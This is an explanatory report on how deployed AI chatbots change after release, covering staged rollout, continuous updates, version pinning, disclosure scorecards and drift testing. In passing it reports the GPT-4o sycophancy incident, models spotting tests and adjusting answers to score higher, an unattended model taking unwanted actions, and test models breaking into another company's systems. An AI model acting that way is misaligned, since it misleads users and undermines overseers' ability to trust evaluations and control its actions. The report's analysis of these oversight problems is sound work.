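# Staged Release, Continuous Updating and Accountability for Deployed AI Systems

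## How a system that keeps changing differs from a finished product

A consumer AI system such as a chatbot keeps changing after its release. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, retrains the model, rewrites its instructions, adjusts its filters and adds tools, often without changing the product's name. Safety testing and much of the law developed around fixed release, in which a maker tests a version, ships it and leaves it unchanged until a separately tested version replaces it.

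Staged release means widening access to a system step by step, with a decision between steps. Continuous updating means changing a system while people are using it, without a distinct new release each time. A safety gate is a point at which someone can stop a release or an update, based on criteria set in advance. A rollback returns users to an earlier version after an update goes wrong.

An electric kettle is a fixed release. The maker settles on a design, tests samples for overheating and electric shock, and manufactures copies that match. If a kettle burns someone, an investigator can ask whether that unit departed from the design or whether the design itself was bad. Apart from wear, the kettle is the same as when it left the factory, so much liability law judges whether a product was defective when it was sold. Certified aircraft parts go through a similar but more formal process. A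 regulator approves the design, the manufacturer shows that each part conforms to it, and a significant design change needs fresh approval.

A chatbot has nothing quite like the approved drawing. The closest equivalent for ChatGPT is the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) call the spec a "living document" and record a revision on 18 August 2026 that removed outdated guidance and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

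### The layers of a chatbot

A model is a set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts text well. Developers first pre-train a base model on a very large body of text, then shape its behaviour through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training, which begins with fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Which signals developers choose, and how much each counts, largely determines how the final model behaves.

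Users deal with a whole system, never with the model's weights alone. When someone types a question, a router may pick which of several models answers. The software puts a system prompt ahead of the question, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. It may add notes from earlier conversations (memory) and passages from the web or a document store (retrieval). The model may call tools, such as a calendar or a payment service. Filters, often separate models called classifiers, check the request or the answer and can block either.

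*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studies changes that providers do not publicly tie to a named version and date. It sorts the parts of a deployed AI system into a model layer (the weights) and a system layer (the components around them). It adds a surface layer for cases where the chatbot behaves differently from the API, the programming interface through which other companies use the same model. Some changes to the weights are easy to overlook, such as quantization, which stores them at lower precision so that the model costs less to run. The paper observes that current governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer, while many changes after launch happen in the system layer.

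Who can make a change depends on the part of the system involved. A system often has a deployer as well as a provider. The deployer uses the system in its own service or work, such as a bank that builds a help desk on someone else's model.

| Part | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Provider | Months, since it takes a new training run |
| Post-training | Provider; sometimes a deployer, on its own copy | Weeks to months |
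| System prompt | Provider in its own app; deployer in its own service | Hours |
| Filters | Provider; a deployer can add its own | Hours for a setting, longer for a retrained classifier |
| Router | Provider | Hours |
| Retrieval | Provider, deployer, and whoever edits the source documents | At any time |
| Memory | The user, by chatting or deleting; the provider, by redesigning the feature | With every conversation |
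| Tools | Provider, deployer, the user who connects an account, and the outside company that runs the tool | At any time |

These speeds are rough estimates based mostly on whether a change means editing a text file or running a training job, but one incident provides actual timings. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong, and staff changed the system prompt late that night. The full rollback began on Monday and took around 24 hours, partly because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI counted five major post-training updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year.

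A deployer controls only some of the items in the table, so its customers can see the system behave differently even when the deployer has changed nothing. New tools can also make mistakes more serious, even if the weights stay the same. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets ChatGPT's agent pay for a purchase once the user has approved the merchant, the items and the total (*Mga note ng pag-release*, 2026, the Filipino-language edition of OpenAI's release notes). If the user approves without looking closely, an error that used to result in bad shopping advice can now result in a charge on their card.

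### From boxed software to the perpetual beta

Companies once sold software as a finished product, on a disc in a box with a version number on the front. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2008) pointed out in *Strategies for a Generative Future* that updates to such software had clear boundaries, so buyers who disliked the trade-offs of a new version could keep the old one.

Web services replaced packaged releases with continuous updates. *What Is Web 2.0* (2005), by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, contrasted Netscape, whose main product was a desktop browser, with Google, which never packaged its search engine: "No scheduled software releases, just continuous improvement." A beta had been a late test version that a company gave to outsiders before the finished one. O'Reilly described a "perpetual beta" that never becomes a finished version. Developers add features every month,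 week or day, and users test them in real time. The photo-sharing site Flickr was deploying new builds as often as every half hour.

O'Reilly made a practical argument for continuous updating. A search engine degrades unless someone re-indexes the web and fights spam every day, so the company that runs it has to work on it daily anyway. It can then watch what people use and learn which features to keep with little extra effort.

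Gmail carried its beta label for five years, until Google removed it in July 2009. The product director, Coleman (2009), wrote in *Gmail leaves beta, launches "Back to Beta" Labs feature* that products like Gmail would "continue to change indefinitely", unlike the "packaged, stagnant software" of earlier decades. According to the Associated Press's *Gmail drops 'beta' label to woo business customers* (2009), Google conceded that it dropped the label more to win business customers, whom the word was scaring off, than to mark any real milestone in development. Google kept changing Gmail after removing the label, so customers could no longer infer from a missing "beta" that a product had stopped changing.

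Network connections extended the practice to physical goods. In 2008, Zittrain was already writing about phones and game consoles that might gain some features and lose others each time the owner switched them on. Carmakers later adopted the practice. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, some built as early as October 2012, because the controls on its Autosteer driver-assistance feature might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) gives the remedy as an over-the-air software update with extra alerts and checks, which required no visit to a garage. Tesla did not concur with the regulator's analysis but agreed to the recall.

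Chatbots also keep changing after release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) has entries for 14 days in October 2026. Some cover only billing or usage allowances, while others cover connecting ChatGPT to users' mail and calendars, replacing the voice model, or putting paying and free users on different versions of GPT-6.

### What this does to safety

A test result describes the version that was tested. If the provider later changes the weights, the prompt or the router, people are using a different system, possibly under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026 to improve its style and quality. It did not change the name. Most changes of this kind are probably harmless, but a user who sees only a product name, and not the identifier of a fixed version, cannot tell which ones are. Providers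 can also misjudge the effect of a change, as OpenAI did when it chose not to proactively announce the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

Remote updating also lets a maker put a fault into a huge number of copies at once, much faster than a factory could turn out that many faulty products. CrowdStrike, a security company, supplies a program called the Falcon sensor that customers install on their computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a faulty configuration file for the sensor at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million and reported that airlines, banks,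 media and healthcare were still suffering disruption after the review came out on 24 July.

A provider that can update a system centrally can also repair it quickly, whereas a kettle recall depends on owners hearing about it and acting. OpenAI was able to restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, in a product with 500 million weekly users according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But reverting an update does not undo its effects. Withdrawing the CrowdStrike file protected machines that connected afterwards but did not fix those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update. A chatbot is easier to restore because it runs on the provider's own servers, but a rollback cannot reverse what people have already done on its advice.

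The maker of a system that keeps changing also keeps control over it after the sale. Zittrain complained that a product or service could be "so quickly reprogrammed without our assent". The GPT-5.5 Instant update is a mild example, since it removed canvas, a workspace for drafting text and code. Paying users could keep using canvas through older models only until OpenAI retired those models, whereas the owner of boxed software could have kept the old version for as long as the computer lasted. The same control can also benefit users, as in the Tesla recall, where the company could add safeguards to cars it had built years before. A maker that can repair a known danger in every copy has a weak excuse for leaving it there, and a rule that applies only at the moment of sale suits such a product badly.

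### How many people, and how often

Staged release and continuous updating are separate choices. Staging determines how many people a change reaches at a time, while continuous updating concerns how often the system changes.

CrowdStrike released updates to two parts of the same product in different ways. It sent new versions of the sensor program to its own staff first, then to early adopters, and then to customers in general, who could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The threat-detection files, which had to keep pace with attackers, went out frequently and without stages. An automatic validator checked them, but on 19 July a bug in the validator let the faulty file through to everyone who was connected.

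| | Separate versions | Continuous updating |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | Boxed software: the new version goes on general sale, and owners of the old one can keep it | CrowdStrike's threat-detection files, as it distributed them up to July 2024 |
| In stages | CrowdStrike's sensor program: staff, early adopters, then all customers | A web service that tries new features daily on part of its site, then extends the popular ones |

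After the outage, CrowdStrike committed to sending its threat-detection files first to a small group of machines (a canary deployment) and then to gradually larger groups. This change moves the files down one cell in the table, but it does not make them occasional, numbered releases.

The web service in the last cell comes from a developer whom O'Reilly quotes. His team put up two or three features a day, took down those that users ignored and rolled out the ones they liked. The team did make a decision between the steps, but based it on popularity. OpenAI's sycophantic update had gone through a similar trial, an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version so that the company can compare their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Flattery can do well in such a test, so a small first stage offers little protection if nobody is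 measuring the right thing.

One product can occupy several cells at once. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-6.1 Sol, a separately named model, in ChatGPT's Work and Codex features, first to Pro subscribers and then more widely. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's tools and features kept changing every few days.

### Discrete updates and learning in use

A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed between updates, however often the provider updates it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers may train a new version on user feedback, but they can test that version before releasing it.

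In continual learning, a system's weights change through use while it is deployed. The essay's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. A frozen CodeBot has no information about a software library released after its training, and it repeats the same mistake on a team's code however often the team corrects it. A learning CodeBot adjusts its weights whenever programmers accept or reject a suggestion. This is useful, but after six months the evaluators' report describes weights that no longer exist. The system can also go wrong without being attacked. Users push back when it refuses a request, many with legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations it learns to refuse less.

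Memory and retrieval can look like continual learning, but a chatbot that recalls a user's name is reading stored text that the software has given to an unchanged model. Someone can delete that text if it is harmful, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that there is not yet a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. In a January 2026 essay, the Initiative said that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models and guessed that it was still fairly far off.

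The GPT-4o episode falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal in training, and thinks they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Users' reactions therefore changed the weights, but in a batch, and OpenAI froze and tested the model before release. The tests missed the fault, but OpenAI still had a known earlier version to return to and a date on which the behaviour had changed. Engineers running a system that learns continuously would have neither unless they saved copies along the way, and they would have to keep re-testing it even when nobody had decided to change anything.

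## Choosing between fixed, staged and continuous release

OpenAI practices what it calls "iterative deployment". It releases a system, watches how people use it, and uses what it learns to build better safeguards and the next system. This combines staged release with continuous updating, so OpenAI's statements include arguments for both. The debate about fixed release is more developed in medicine, where regulators have had to decide whether an algorithm may change at all after they have reviewed it.

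### Continuous updating

Laboratory testing misses some problems because nobody can predict every way people will use or abuse an AI system. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after its training ended, according to *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), and still concluded that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". A provider that runs the model on its own servers can see the misuse that occurs and respond to it.

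OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for long periods. While a limited number of staff used it under monitoring, the model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is the company's own account, and because the failures came to light during internal use, it supports a small, closely monitored first stage better than it supports learning from public use.

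A model may also behave differently when it detects a laboratory test. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian-language report on a later OpenAI publication, explains that fixed tests cover only known risks and selected environments, and that models can recognise test patterns and adjust their answers to score higher. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for violations. The agents can find a fault, but measuring how often it occurs in ordinary work requires observing that work.

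OpenAI's second argument is that society needs time to adapt, and adapts better in small steps. *How we think about safety and alignment* links this to a change in how the company expects AI to progress. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single leap. On that view, the only way to prepare is to treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. It says that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because experience with each system helps to make the next one safe.

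How far this holds depends on how similar each system is to the next. Responding to OpenAI's post in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with minor changes each time, and that some OpenAI systems could differ a lot from their predecessors. OpenAI concedes part of this, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive". Small changes also help people and institutions, such as schools and banks, adapt only if they know about the changes.

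Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, supported iterative deployment and said that the company had already practised it with GPT-2 in 2019. He objected instead to the burden of proof he thought the post set up, under which concerns count as alarmist and nobody acts on them without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. A provider that learns from use still has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to stop.

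The third argument is that the provider can repair faults quickly, as in the GPT-4o rollback, but this holds only while the provider controls the system. In a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020 so that it could broaden access over time and respond to misuse, whereas nobody can adjust access to a model that is already open source. A company that publishes a model's weights has in effect made a fixed release that it cannot recall.

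### Consent, and harm that cannot be undone

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry would be allowed to do this. But web companies commonly experiment on users without their consent, though that doesn't make it acceptable. The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent* describes a five-year experiment involving the LinkedIn algorithm that suggests people users may know. It included 20 million users, none of whom knew about it or had consented.

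A 2015 post for Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center argues that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than trusting one's intuition and imposing version A on everyone. It uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to object to the experiment while accepting untested innovations from powerful companies without seeing the same risk in them. The argument is good when a provider would otherwise have shipped the change to all its users, but poor when the provider could have learned the same thing in a laboratory. It also does not settle whether either version was fit to release.

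In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) accepts that introducing a new technology is a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma that people can change a technology early on, before they know its effects, but struggle to change it once they know them because it has become entrenched. Anticipating effects helps, but surprises remain, so van de Poel favours introducing technologies gradually and monitoring them. He draws on Karl Popper, who preferred limited social experiments to revolutionary change.

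Van de Poel then asks when such an experiment is acceptable. He rejects individual informed consent as the test because nobody can identify everyone a technology may affect, and each of those people would hold a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. The information a rational person would need may also not exist yet. He instead proposes 16 conditions derived from the ethics of medical research. The table applies eight of them to chatbots; the right-hand column is an interpretation, not part of his framework.

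| Van de Poel's condition | What it could mean for a chatbot update |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks remains | Laboratory tests come before public trials |
| The experimenters are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment | Someone on duty has the authority to order a rollback |
| They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more | Access widens only after someone has looked at the results |
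| Subjects are informed | The provider publishes a dated note of the change |
| A democratically legitimised body approves | A public authority sets the rules for high-risk changes, since it cannot review every update |
| Subjects can withdraw | Users can stay on the earlier version for a time |
| Vulnerable people stay out, receive extra protection or benefit particularly | Children's accounts do not receive experimental versions first |
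| Harm is reversible, or the victims receive compensation | The provider keeps records that let it trace and help the people affected |

Withdrawal is hard to offer to everyone an AI system affects. A user can close an account, but someone who receives a scam message written with a chatbot never opened one. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the same framework to AI at work, where an employee may have little say over which assistant the employer installs. Van de Poel's demand for collective approval matters most for people who cannot easily withdraw.

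Some harms also happen too fast, or last too long, for a provider to learn from them safely. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to severe risks that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable". A system that reaches the framework's "High" capability level must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. So OpenAI does not propose to find out from public use whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

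This leaves many harms that are permanent for one person but nowhere near catastrophic for society. A framework built around severe, society-wide risk does little for someone who stops taking medication because a flattering chatbot encouraged it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, called OpenAI's post "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without proper sandboxing (testing in a closed environment). That criticism is unfair to a system that has been through months of testing, but it is reasonable for any particular fault that an easy test would have caught.

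### Fixed release

With a fixed release, the tester's report and the regulator's approval apply to the version that people use. After an accident, an investigator can run that version again on the same input, though with a chatbot this may take many runs because the software usually picks its words partly at random. The investigator can also rule out a later update as the cause, because the maker has changed nothing since the tests. Marcus's demand that companies make sure a system is safe before releasing it fits fixed release most naturally.

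Medical regulators have faced this choice. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) describes a "locked" regime, in which a maker may sell only the version it submitted for review before marketing, and an "adaptive" regime, in which it may sell an algorithm that adapts to changing conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued a draft framework on the question in April 2019. Babic and colleagues think that both the FDA's approach and the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms miss the central risks, which come from how an algorithm and its data relate.

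They name three. Suppose that a hospital uses a locked algorithm to flag patients who are likely to deteriorate.

- **Covariate shift** means that the inputs change. The hospital begins to admit patients from a nursing home, who are much older than those in the training data.
- **Concept drift** means that the same inputs come to imply something different. Doctors adopt a new treatment, and a blood result that used to signal danger no longer does.
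- **Instability** means that small differences produce large ones. Two nearly identical patients receive very different scores.

Locking the algorithm prevents none of these. In the first two cases, its performance decays even though its weights stay the same. A chatbot's safety filter may well decay faster than the hospital's algorithm, because people deliberately search for wording that it misses. CrowdStrike released threat-detection files so often for a similar reason. A chatbot can get newer facts through retrieval while its weights stay frozen, but then only part of the system is fixed.

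How fast a particular system decays will differ from one hospital to another, so the maker has to measure performance where people use the product. Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and less on plans that makers write in advance for future changes. In Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, they warn that subtle, often unrecognised updates can lead to "large and costly mistakes", as can new types of data. A locked system avoids the danger from updates but is still exposed to new types of data, so its advantage is real but smaller than the word "locked" suggests.

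Locking can also discourage repairs. If each change needs a new application, the maker pays for the application, risks a refusal or a long wait, and draws attention to a weakness in a product already on sale. It may leave the weakness unfixed instead. A regulator can reduce this problem by making small corrections easier to approve, but this means reviewing them less closely.

Fixed release suits narrow tasks in settings that change slowly, where mistakes are hard to undo. It suits an insulin dose calculator, for example, but not a chatbot that people ask about this week's news. Even with the calculator, someone has to monitor the results, and the maker has to replace it when they become less accurate.

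### Staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing larger and larger models over several months. OpenAI later said this was to "give people time to assess the properties of these models". Whether each stage brings a larger model or more users, a staged release exposes fewer people to a fault while evidence is still coming in. If a model is good at finding security holes, a staged release can also let the people who maintain important software use it to find and patch theirs before attackers have it.

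OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, follows a similar order. The company sandboxes models during research. During internal use, it tests their alignment (whether they act as people intend) and monitors them closely. Once outsiders have access, it protects against misuse at scale.

Staged release guards against the risk that a provider's tests are worse than it thinks. It is most useful when a model can do something its predecessors could not, or when the last step is to publish the weights, which cannot be undone. A narrow first release would find nothing new if the provider's tests brought out every dangerous capability, it left a safety margin in case they had not, and its filters and monitoring stopped misuse. Few providers can claim to meet these conditions. Even OpenAI, which has large resources for testing, ran evaluations that missed what its long-running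 model did in internal use. Staging also helps little when a new model barely improves on the last one, because there is not much change to smooth out.

Staging also gives some people access before others, so someone has to choose who goes first. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reported that GPT-5.6 went first to a small group of partners, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". A company with early access can build products on the new model, or use it to check its defences, while its competitors wait. Van de Poel's framework calls for a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, which is hard to reconcile with an unpublished list of partners.

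Releasing first to a random sample of users is fairer than releasing to a list of partners, and it gives better evidence. Large companies with security departments do not use a chatbot the way a lonely teenager does, so a trial among partners may never reveal the faults that would hurt the teenager. But a random sample will include some people with bad intentions. A provider therefore has good reason to select the first users of a model that could help attackers, but not the first users of an ordinary change in a chatbot's tone or memory. When it does select them, it can limit the unfairness by publishing its criteria and the date on which it will review them.

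### The cost of waiting

Precautions can be expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then tightened security in the environments where it trains and tests models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), this took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and research delays. The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

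A company that bears such costs alone may lose customers to a rival that does not. Some people make the same argument about countries. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that opponents of a slowdown think restrictions on AI research could let China overtake the United States. In 2023, OpenAI called for global governance so that "no one cuts corners to get ahead". Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, has since said the industry needs to slow down.

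One recent case counts against the worry about rivals. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of its standard for staying within the scope that users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later and, by OpenAI's account, beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work. If that is right, the delay did not leave OpenAI behind, at least on that test, though a smaller company might not have been able to wait that long.

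The competition argument is mostly about delays of this length or longer. It applies much less to limiting an update to a small share of users for a week. But even a week's delay can harm users who need the update.

### One flaw and two updates

The inputs in this example are invented. A chatbot has a billion conversations a day, and a flaw causes harm in one conversation out of 100,000, or 10,000 a day. The provider can release an update to everyone at once or hold it at 1% of conversations for seven days.

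Suppose first that the update introduces the flaw. If everyone gets the update at once and engineers need three days to find the flaw and reverse the update, there are 30,000 cases. If only 1% of users get it, there are 100 cases a day, or 700 in a week.

Now suppose the old version already has the flaw and the update removes it. An immediate rollout ends the harm. The staged rollout leaves 99% of conversations on the old version, which results in 9,900 cases a day. Over seven days, that is 69,300 cases the immediate rollout would have prevented.

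| | Everyone at once | 1% for seven days |
|---|---|---|
| The update introduces the flaw | 30,000 cases | 700 cases |
| The update removes the flaw | 0 cases | 69,300 cases |

The figure of 700 depends on somebody noticing 100 bad conversations a day among ten million. If nobody does, the provider widens access at the end of the week and the flaw reaches everyone anyway.

Engineers usually cannot be sure that a repair won't introduce a new fault. Say there is a one-in-ten chance that it does, and that if everyone had the update, engineers would find the fault and reverse the update after three days. The old flaw would then return for the other four days of the week, adding 40,000 cases. Even so, the immediate rollout does less expected harm over the week unless the new fault is roughly 22 times as harmful per day as the old one. A new fault can be that much worse, as CrowdStrike's faulty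 file was.

A shorter stage is often a sensible compromise for an urgent repair. Six hours at 1% would cover 2.5 million conversations, enough to reveal a fault that crashes the service or makes the chatbot refuse everything, but it would allow 2,475 cases that an immediate rollout would have prevented. A new capability is better suited to a longer stage, because the other users only wait a week for something they have never had, and three days may be far too short to discover a harm that nobody has thought to look for. It is better to ship urgent repairs and new capabilities separately, because changes in the same update have to be released at the same speed.

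## Identifying which version was tested and which is in use

A provider has to know which version each user has before it can run a staged release or rely on its test results. A chatbot's name usually doesn't identify the version.

### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

A snapshot is one unchanging version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 in OpenAI's API. An alias is a stable name, such as gpt-5, that points to whichever snapshot the provider currently serves. Developers pin a snapshot by writing its identifier into their software, which then keeps calling that snapshot until they change the identifier or the provider retires the model.

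Pinning lets a bank test its help desk against a model that will still be available next week. But the bank must then notice for itself when a newer snapshot fixes a flaw, test that snapshot, and switch to it. If the bank uses the alias instead, it gets the fix automatically, along with any new faults.

Abraham and Bucknall trace deepseek-chat, an alias that developers have been able to call in the Chinese company DeepSeek's API since May 2024. Over 19 months, the model behind the alias changed across ten documented releases. Developers could follow these changes in DeepSeek's public release notes, but the name in their own code stayed the same.

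A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Since its Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used identifiers without dates for fixed snapshots, so developers have to check the documentation.

Even a dated identifier normally identifies only the weights, and the provider can still change the system prompt, filters or router around them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

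The same model can also run differently depending on which company hosts it. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI and Groq both serve OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs the weights, but Groq does not.

A model can also behave differently in a chatbot than through an API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, each through ChatGPT and through the API. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of the four systems. OpenAI's documentation described the API versions as a way to evaluate how the models behave in ChatGPT. Yet GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through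 the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. The researchers assumed that the underlying models were identical but could not check this, so they could not tell whether the differences came from the weights or from the software around them.

### The Silent Updates scorecard

In their August 2026 preprint, Abraham and Bucknall measured how much outsiders can learn about such changes. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The 29 questions covered topics including versioning, changelogs, retirement of old models and safety evaluations. They also used four separate questions to assess the documentation of seven hosts, which serve models made by others.

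The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Six of the seven hosts met three of their four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two.

| What the provider does | How many do it |
|---|---|
| Exposes versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
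| Documents an identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of the snapshots its aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the tested snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider trace an API response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |
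| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

Most providers publish detailed safety test results, so the low numbers near the bottom do not mean that they neglect testing. The problem is with what Abraham and Bucknall call the chain of custody, a term from the handling of evidence. An outsider should be able to connect the model that answers an API call to the snapshot in the safety report and to the content policy that applied to it. They found no provider for which this was possible.

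GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample. An auditor checking its safety results can find scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main in the 40-page system card, OpenAI's report on the model. The API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced the scores, so the auditor has to guess. Because OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, the auditor also can't tell which revision of the policies governed the tested system.

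Anthropic came closest to matching the version tested with the version in use. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it evaluated the final released snapshot, which has an identifier that customers can call. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a cautious way to estimate danger, but it does not show how the released version performed.

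Even a precise model name in an API response would only be the provider's own statement. The host Replicate goes further by identifying each deployment with a content hash, a short string computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. An evaluator can record the hash during a test and later compare it with the hash of the version in use. Replicate also keeps old versions available. Replicate's system shows that permanent identifiers are practical, though customers still rely on the host to run the files that match the hash. A chatbot provider would also need hashes for its prompt, filters and router.

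### Limits of the scorecard, and of outside testing

One person scored all the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. The preprint is also inconsistent about how many of the nine providers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. The figure is four in the text and three in the score printed beside it, a minority in both cases.

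The study uses only public evidence, which suits its aim of measuring what outsiders can verify but reveals little about providers' internal practice. A provider could keep perfect private records and still score zero on several questions. Meta's API was open only to a limited group for part of the study, so its low score may partly reflect restricted access.

Providers' terms of service may restrict researchers who want to fill the gap with their own tests. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere does so explicitly, prohibiting use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five forbid customers to use the service to develop competing products, in wording that might extend to benchmarking. Treating an academic safety test as a competing product would be a stretch, but researchers who depend on API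 access may not want to risk losing it. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports linked the decision partly to benchmarking. In their preprint, Abraham and Bucknall propose events that should trigger disclosure or re-testing, and recommend legal protection for people who benchmark in good faith for research or oversight.

### Evidence that behaviour drifts

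In the best-known early study of drift, recounted in Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Critics objected that the researchers had mistaken changed formatting for lost ability. For example, if a model starts putting formatting marks around its code, a test that runs the whole reply as a program will fail, even though the code may be as good as before. Chauvin and colleagues add that the versions were publicly known to be different. The study therefore showed that behaviour can change between versions, but not that OpenAI had secretly altered a fixed one.

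A change in the format of a model's output can break a program that expects a particular format, even if a person could ignore the change. In a small manual trial of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some versions added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and that Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. In the same trial, Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the researchers took as a sign of silent infrastructure changes. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce different code on two attempts even if nobody has changed it.

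Kaplan addresses this problem with a null test. The tester takes two samples from the same unchanged model and measures the difference between them, which should come only from chance. Only a difference larger than this counts as drift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had done something similar by asking the same version the same questions again, and reported that its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

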